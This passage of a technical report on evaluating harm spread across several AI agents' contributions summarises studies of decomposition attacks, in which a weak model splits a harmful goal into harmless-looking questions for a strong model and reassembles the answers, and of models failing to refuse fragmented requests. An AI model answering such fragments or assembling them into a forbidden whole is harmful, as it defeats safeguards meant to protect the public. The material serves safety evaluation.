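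The baseline shows that the strong model's program made a difference. The strong model supplied the competence, but its program was sound until the weak model introduced the flaw by editing it. In another experiment, the contributions are even further from the goal. The weak model invents three harmless tasks related to a malicious script, the strong model solves them, and the weak model writes the script using those solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Claude 3 Opus's solutions. In both experiments, the contributions enabled the harm but did not by themselves add up to it.

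The tasks are synthetic, GPT-4 judged the code without running it, and the models are old. The design is still a good one for an evaluator to copy, because both baselines use the same assembler as the combined run.

### When the assembler is already strong

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for producing test questions. A model rewrites existing multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects into harder, more harmful ones. The method keeps a question only if several capable models agree on the answer, safety-trained models refuse to answer it, and weak models get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates pass, which leaves 50 questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

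A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, breaks each question into harmless-looking ones, a strong model answers them, and the weak model picks the final answer. The weak model sees the original question and may use its general knowledge, so the score includes its own contribution by design. Brown and colleagues keep that contribution low by choosing questions that the weak model can't answer. With weak models in every role, the procedure gets only 28% to 33% of the biology questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With GPT-5 answering the harmless-looking questions, the best version of the procedure gets 51% right. GPT-5 gets only 1.3% right when asked the original questions directly, because it refuses nearly all of them.

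With stronger assemblers the picture changes:

| Assembler | Alone | With GPT-5's answers | With Gemini 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Qwen3-235B got 73% right both with GPT-5's answers and by itself, so the combination did not raise its score. Llama gained 37 points, but Brown and colleagues note that its score alone is lower partly because it refused some questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater willingness to answer when other answers are already there. Because of such refusals, a baseline can understate what the assembler knows.

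Splitting a question also loses information. On an older set of questions that a strong model answers without refusing, splitting them did worse than asking the model directly. An answer assembled from fragments can therefore understate the contributing model's knowledge.

### Keeping the assembler fixed

An evaluator can compare contributors by using the same assembler for all of them. Liao and colleagues do this with 600 harmful goals. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed breaks each goal into five neutral questions, and a different model answers them in each run. The same Qwen model then assembles the answers under the strict rule described earlier. Four judge models compare the assembled results for pairs of answering models and decide which result would be more useful for the goal.

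Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models' answers tended to produce more useful results. Since nothing else varied, the difference comes from the answers. However, the four judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three chose the same winner for 81% of the goals, but all four did so for only 20.5%.

The strict rule limits what the assembler adds only as far as the assembler follows it, and the experiment never runs the assembler without answers. The experiment can therefore show which model's answers are more useful, but not how much of the final text the assembler could have written alone.

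The paper's theorem has the same limit. Let R be the probability that the assembled text is forbidden when the model under test supplies the answers, and R\* the same probability when the answers come from an ideal model of the training data. For k questions,

|R − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2),

where Δ measures how far the tested model's answers are from the ideal ones on average. With five questions and Δ = 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 16 percentage points. So if the training data contains the pieces of something harmful, a better model comes closer to supplying them. But the theorem holds for any assembler, including one that ignores the answers and writes a forbidden text every time. Both probabilities are then 1, the difference is 0, and the answers have contributed nothing.

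### Assemblers that refuse

Models rarely refuse to supply the fragments. Across the eight models Liao and colleagues tested, 3.2% of the answers to the neutral questions were outright refusals, and another 7.2% were partial refusals that still gave some useful information. GPT-5.2 refused outright in only 1.8% of cases but partially in 19.2%, so it may often have detected a risk but still supplied a usable piece.

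An assembler sees all the fragments and could in principle recognise the whole. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on this. They split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which states the full request, and asked the model to describe the complete procedure based on the facts in the text. In some versions, they scattered the fragments through a long passage from an unrelated book. For comparison, they also put each request into the text in one piece.

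| Form of the request | Fully carried out, no other text | Fully carried out, 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| In one piece | 0% | 5% |
| In fragments | 45% | 58% |

The models failed to refuse mainly because they didn't treat the reconstructed request as harmful. Difficulty piecing the requests together explains little of the failure. In a control test, the small model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of harmless requests divided in the same way. More reasoning reduced compliance. At the longest length tested, GPT-oss-120b fully carried out 88% of the fragmented requests with low reasoning effort and 37% with high effort.

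The fragments in this study combine to form a request, and the model generates the harmful content itself. The study therefore tests whether an assembler detects a harmful aim, not whether the agents' contributions contain the means to carry it out.

The results depended heavily on which model assembled the fragments. At the longest length, GPT-5.2 fully carried out about 22% of requests and Gemini 3 Flash about 94%, averaged over the three ways of dividing a request. An evaluator who assembled agents' contributions with GPT-5.2 might therefore find most of them harmless, while one who used Gemini 3 Flash might find nearly all of the same contributions harmful.

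Removing the refusals, as Liao and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem. If the evaluator must use a model that can refuse, a refusal should count as a broken assembly, because it leaves no artifact to judge. Fu and colleagues' harmless control is also worth copying, since an assembler that can't put together a harmless document from similar fragments is too weak for its failures to count as evidence of safety.

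## Checking that the reconstruction is faithful

A weak assembler can miss a harmful combination, and a strong one can add something that no agent wrote. Before evaluators report a verdict on a rebuilt artifact, they need to rule out three errors, each of which calls for a different test:

| Error | How it could happen in the nightly report | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The assembler created the harm | Agent B never calls its upload function, and the assembler adds the call | Remove the lines that no contribution contains and repeat the hazard check |
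| The assembler lost the harm | The merge keeps an old line, so the report has only sales totals | Divide a program known to leak, reassemble it and see whether it still leaks |
| One contribution carried the harm alone | Agent A also posts the records on a public web page | Add each contribution by itself to the original program and run the hazard check |

The first test is for new lines because resolving a conflict rarely requires any. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that 87% of resolutions used only lines already in the two conflicting versions. A new line can still be correct, since two functions may need a connecting line to work together. If the harm disappears without that line, the evaluator should say so and consider whether the company would have added the same line.

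Comparing lines doesn't help when a model rewrites the whole artifact. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), a merging agent received two incompatible halves of a program. With the full specification, it scored 88.9%, about the same as a single agent working alone (88.3%). The correct code may therefore have come mostly from the specification rather than the halves. An evaluator who wants to know what the contributions do by themselves shouldn't describe the harm to the assembler. If the assembler needs a goal, the evaluator should also run it with the goal alone as a baseline.

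Lost contributions are easy to overlook because the remaining program may work well. In *Aegis OS* (2026), lost updates left a shared file with only one of three coding agents' features. Running each contribution's tests on the assembled program would reveal a missing feature.

### The round-trip test

In a round-trip test, the evaluator splits a known whole into parts, has the assembler rejoin them, and compares the result with that whole. For the nightly report, the evaluator could take a version that leaks, save it as three patches to the original program, and merge them under the usual assembly rule. If the reassembled program no longer leaks, the assembler has removed the harmful behavior. Repeating the test with a harmless program shows whether the assembler introduces harmful behavior.

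Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used round trips to test how well 19 language models edit documents from 52 professional fields. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. For each field, they wrote a program that extracts the documents' content before comparing them. Changing 200 g of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

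The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 96.8% of the content by this measure after one round trip and 80.9% after ten in a row. Most of the damage came from a few large errors, and tasks that involved splitting and merging were among the hardest for the model the researchers analysed in this respect. The weaker models mainly deleted content, while the stronger ones mainly corrupted it, so counting the entries in the merged accounts would miss many of the stronger models' errors, such as a wrong amount. Python code was much easier, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

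The models in this study are older than current ones, so the scores matter less than the method. The same model divided and reassembled the document, so the score doesn't show which step caused an error. To test only the assembler, an evaluator should divide the original document with a simple program. The assembler must not see the original, because it could just copy it.

A reconstruction can match the original's content and still behave differently, so comparing content is not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and continued with a fixed script, so no language model could cause differences. The restored copies had the same content hashes as the originals and started with the same random seed, but they behaved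 differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshot had not recorded the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. After the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states matched. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state agreed. An evaluator therefore has to compare the rebuilt artifact with the original run, or with a separate run that repeats every step from the start. Comparing only the final grades would also have missed the problem, because they matched in every case, so the comparison should include the actions along the way.

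For the nightly report, the evaluator should compare the text of the two programs, then run both in identical sandboxes and compare their uploads, errors and the results of both checks. Passing this test shows that the assembler can handle parts that fit together. Agents' real contributions may overlap, so the evaluator should also try a harder division, such as one where two patches give the report file different names.

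### Leaving out one contribution at a time

Even a faithful reconstruction doesn't show which contributions the harm depends on. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) use the common definition of a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. To prove that something is a cause, one has to remove it and check that the effect disappears. The leave-one-out test does this for each contribution in turn.

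Let W be the artifact built from all n contributions, and let W₋ᵢ be the artifact built by the same assembly rule without contribution i. The function check F is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and h is the hazard check as before.

The claim is that a working artifact is harmful and that every contribution is necessary for the harm. The first half requires

F(W) = 1 and h(W) = 1.

For the second half, the harm has to disappear whenever one contribution is missing, so h(W₋ᵢ) = 0 for every i. But h is also 0 for a program that crashes before it can do anything. To exclude that explanation, each reduced version has to work as well:

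F(W₋ᵢ) = 1 and h(W₋ᵢ) = 0 for every i from 1 to n.

The function check should cover only what a version is supposed to do. Without agent A's change, the second office receives sales totals instead of full records, which is correct for that version. The nightly report then passes the test:

| Version | What the function check confirms | F | Are customer records public? | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | The second office gets full records, and the website loads its pictures | 1 | Yes | 1 |
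| Without A | The second office gets totals, and the website loads its pictures | 1 | No | 0 |
| Without B | The company's server has full records, and the website loads its pictures | 1 | No | 0 |
| Without C | The second office gets full records | 1 | No | 0 |

Suppose agent A also wrote a small function that names the report file, and B's upload code calls it. Without A's contribution, the program crashes and publishes nothing. This doesn't show that the full records were necessary for the harm, because removing the naming function alone would cause the same crash.

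Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, calls such a result unresolved, along with any version that doesn't build. The evaluator should record these results separately, as with other broken assemblies, and then try a smaller removal. Here, that means keeping A's naming function and restoring only the line that exported sales totals. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, admit an attack to their benchmark only if it passes a leave-one-out test in which every reduced version still works.

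The test doesn't detect harm that the assembler created. If the assembler added the missing call to B's upload function, all the conditions in the table could still hold. The evaluator can solve this by treating the assembler's own lines as one more contribution and leaving them out as well.

The results also don't measure each agent's share of responsibility. Removing any one of the three changes stops the leak, so each seems fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) discusses the same problem for the steps of a single agent and divides responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages how much a part adds over all the orders in which the parts could be combined. The leak appears only when the last of the three changes is added, and each change is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of one third.

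Shah's method reruns the agent from the chosen step, so the agent may also act differently in later steps. Rebuilding the artifact without one contribution leaves all the others unchanged. In the nightly report, rebuilding without A's change shows that this program would not leak without it. To learn whether the team would still have caused a leak if A had never taken part, the evaluator would have to rerun B and C.

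### Where the leave-one-out test fails

The leave-one-out test can miss a cause when two contributions have the same effect. Suppose a fourth agent, D, adds a backup that copies the report to the same public storage as B's upload. The records are still published if only one of the two is removed, so neither counts as necessary under the test, although removing both would stop the leak.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the example of Bob, who dies of poison that both Jane and Julie gave him. If each dose was enough to kill him, he would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him.

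If the harm remains after a contribution is removed, the evaluator can leave that contribution out and repeat the test on the rest. For example, if changes A, B and C still cause the leak without D, and A, C and D still cause it without B, the evaluator can report that each combination causes the leak.

A set of contributions can also pass the leave-one-out test even though a single one is enough to cause harm. Suppose a full report is in private storage, and three agents each run a command that switches the storage between private and public. All three commands together leave the report public, and any two leave it private, so the set passes the test. But any one of the commands alone would also have made the report public.

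Cleve and Zeller call a set 1-minimal if removing any single member stops the failure, which is what the leave-one-out test establishes. A set is fully minimal only if no smaller subset fails. The two are the same if adding a contribution never removes harm, but switches and repairs break this assumption. Testing each contribution alone takes n more builds and would catch the three commands. Only testing every subset rules out all such cases, and the cost soon becomes impractical:

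| Contributions | Builds for leave-one-out (n + 1) | Time | Builds for every subset (2ⁿ) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 minutes | 8 | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 11 | 35 minutes | 1,024 | 2.3 days |
| 20 | 21 | 67 minutes | 1,048,576 | 6.3 years |

The times are based on 190 seconds per build and test, the average in one of Cleve and Zeller's experiments. Modern computers are faster and can run many tests at once, but each additional contribution still doubles the number of subsets.

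If the contributions consist of thousands of small edits, even removing them one at a time takes too long. Cleve and Zeller's method, delta debugging, removes large groups of edits first and tries smaller groups when that doesn't help. They used it after a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working properly with another program. The release contained 8,721 edits, and the method found the one responsible in 470 tests. Grouping the edits by the function they belonged to cut this to 97 tests, because related edits stayed together and more of the reduced versions worked.

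### The STALE benchmark

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* introduces STALE, a benchmark that runs the same tests on two patches separately and on the merged program. The paper starts with an example of two agents working on a service that keeps prices in a database:

1. Agent A adds a cache, which stores each price after the first lookup so that later lookups are faster. A also changes the function that updates a price, so that it deletes the stored copy.
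2. Agent B, who can't see A's work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.
3. After the merge, somebody looks up a price of 100, and the cache stores it.
4. B's function changes the price in the database to 80.
5. The next lookup still returns 100, because B's function didn't delete the stored copy.

Both patches are correct alone and they merge cleanly, so this is a semantic conflict. To count such failures, let T_A and T_B be the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and T_AB the set that fails with both. The measure is

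Δ = number of tests in T_AB that are in neither T_A nor T_B.

A run shows interference if Δ is greater than zero. The researchers merge the exact patches they tested individually, so differences between two runs of an agent can't affect the result.

Their first grading procedure reported interference that didn't exist. It ran each patch alone only on the tests for its own task, but ran the merged program on the tests for both tasks. Suppose one of the tests for A's task checks that the first line of the nightly report contains the column names, as it always has. Agent B adds a title above that line and breaks the test without any help from A:

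| Procedure | A's patch alone | B's patch alone | Merged program | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Passes | Not tested | Fails | Interference |
| Corrected | Passes | Fails | Fails | B's patch is at fault |

The first procedure therefore counted faults in one contribution as faults of the combination. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could prevent the graders from applying the hidden tests consistently. After the researchers discarded those edits and ran the combined set of tests on every version, nearly all the interference disappeared.

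After the correction, only one of 834 runs on real changes to Django, a framework for building websites, showed interference. The runs covered 417 pairs of pull requests that developers had reviewed and merged. An agent based on a GPT-5-class model redid each change from its description, separately from the other change in the pair. The researchers also checked that neither change was already partly present in the agents' starting version, which could have hidden a conflict. In one batch, about a third of the rejected pairs had an unsuitable starting version.

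The researchers constructed tasks covering 12 existing functions and three kinds of change, and ran each combination three times. Interference occurred in 105 of the 108 runs. In one task, a scripted patch renames a Django function that converts the letters in a phone number to digits. An agent based on GPT-5.5 writes a new function that removes spaces and hyphens, then calls the old name. The new function works alone but fails after the merge. When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

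Neither figure estimates how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary parallel work. Developers may have made the real changes compatible before merging them, while the constructed tasks always include a breaking change. An estimate would need records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

The figure of one in 834 may also be too low. In the price example, a test that calls B's function fails on A's patch alone because that patch doesn't contain the function. Taken literally, the formula for Δ would then exclude the failure that the paper uses to explain the problem. For the constructed tasks, the researchers describe a looser criterion, which requires only that the agent's patch passes alone and fails after the scripted change, so the two results may not be directly comparable. However, the developers' own patches merged without failing any hidden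 tests in the pairs that the researchers examined, which suggests that real interference among reviewed changes is rare.

A hazard check avoids this problem if it can run on every version. For example, an evaluator can try, as a stranger, to download customer records from the original program, from a version with any one change, and from the merged program. The results show whether the harm was there from the start, came with one contribution, or appears only when the changes are combined. STALE tests only pairs and notes that larger groups may fail even if every pair works, as happens in the nightly report.

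### Repeating the verdict under several assembly rules

A reconstruction can pass all these tests and the verdict can still depend on which assembly rule the evaluators chose. In a sensitivity check, evaluators rebuild the artifact from the same contributions under several reasonable rules and repeat the hazard check on each result.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, made a similar comparison for ordinary function. Their benchmark, ParallACT, gives two agents separate requests that affect the same code. In contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions to the two requests clash, although a joint solution exists. In complementary tasks, each agent's code depends on the other's. The researchers combined every pair of patches in three ways: applying both edits together, merging them with Git, and resolving conflicts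 with the small model that Khatua and colleagues trained. These are the success rates for agents that didn't know about each other:

| Assembly rule | Claude Opus 4.8, contradictory | Open-weight models, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edits together | 10% | 7% | 51% | 41% |
| Git merge | 14% | 9% | 54% | 44% |
| Trained model | 16% | 19% | 54% | 52% |
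| Any of the three | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |

On contradictory tasks, combining the same patches with the trained model instead of Git doubled the open-weight models' success rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best rule, the agents solved far fewer contradictory tasks than a single agent given both requests, which solved about 60%. The choice of rule therefore affected the size of the gap, but not the conclusion that agents working separately do much worse.

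Mediratta and colleagues count a task as solved if any of the three rules produces working code, because they want to know how much a later merge could recover. In a hazard check, the same convention would count a run as harmful if any rule produces harm. An evaluator should also report how many runs are harmful under every rule. If the first rate is 40% and the second is 35%, the choice of rule matters little, but if the second is 5%, most of the runs counted as harmful are harmful under only some of the rules.

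The evaluator should choose the rules before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, it is easy to keep adding rules until one gives the expected answer. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a suitable procedure from finance. AI agents repeated the main analysis of each of 324 papers using different reasonable choices. One agent fixed the list of alternatives before any agent calculated their results, and the agents then reported how many alternatives supported the paper's claim.

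It also helps to find out which choice changes the conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed one immigration dataset in many ways. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended towards negative conclusions, while those that used the number arriving tended towards positive ones. Reporting only the share of positive results would have hidden how much that choice mattered.

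For the nightly report, an evaluator could start with the program and storage settings that the log records for the run at 2:00 on Tuesday, then change one thing at a time:

| What the evaluator changes | Are customer records public? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Merges B's work before A's | Yes |
| Starts with an empty report folder | Yes |
| Uses each agent's latest work from before 2:00 | No |
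| Uses new, private storage | No |

The verdict depends on which version of A's work the program contained and on the storage settings, but not on the order of merging or on old files. The log shows that the run used A's first version and public storage, so the two harmless results don't count against the verdict. Without the log, the evaluator could say only that the program leaked if it still contained A's first version and the storage was public.
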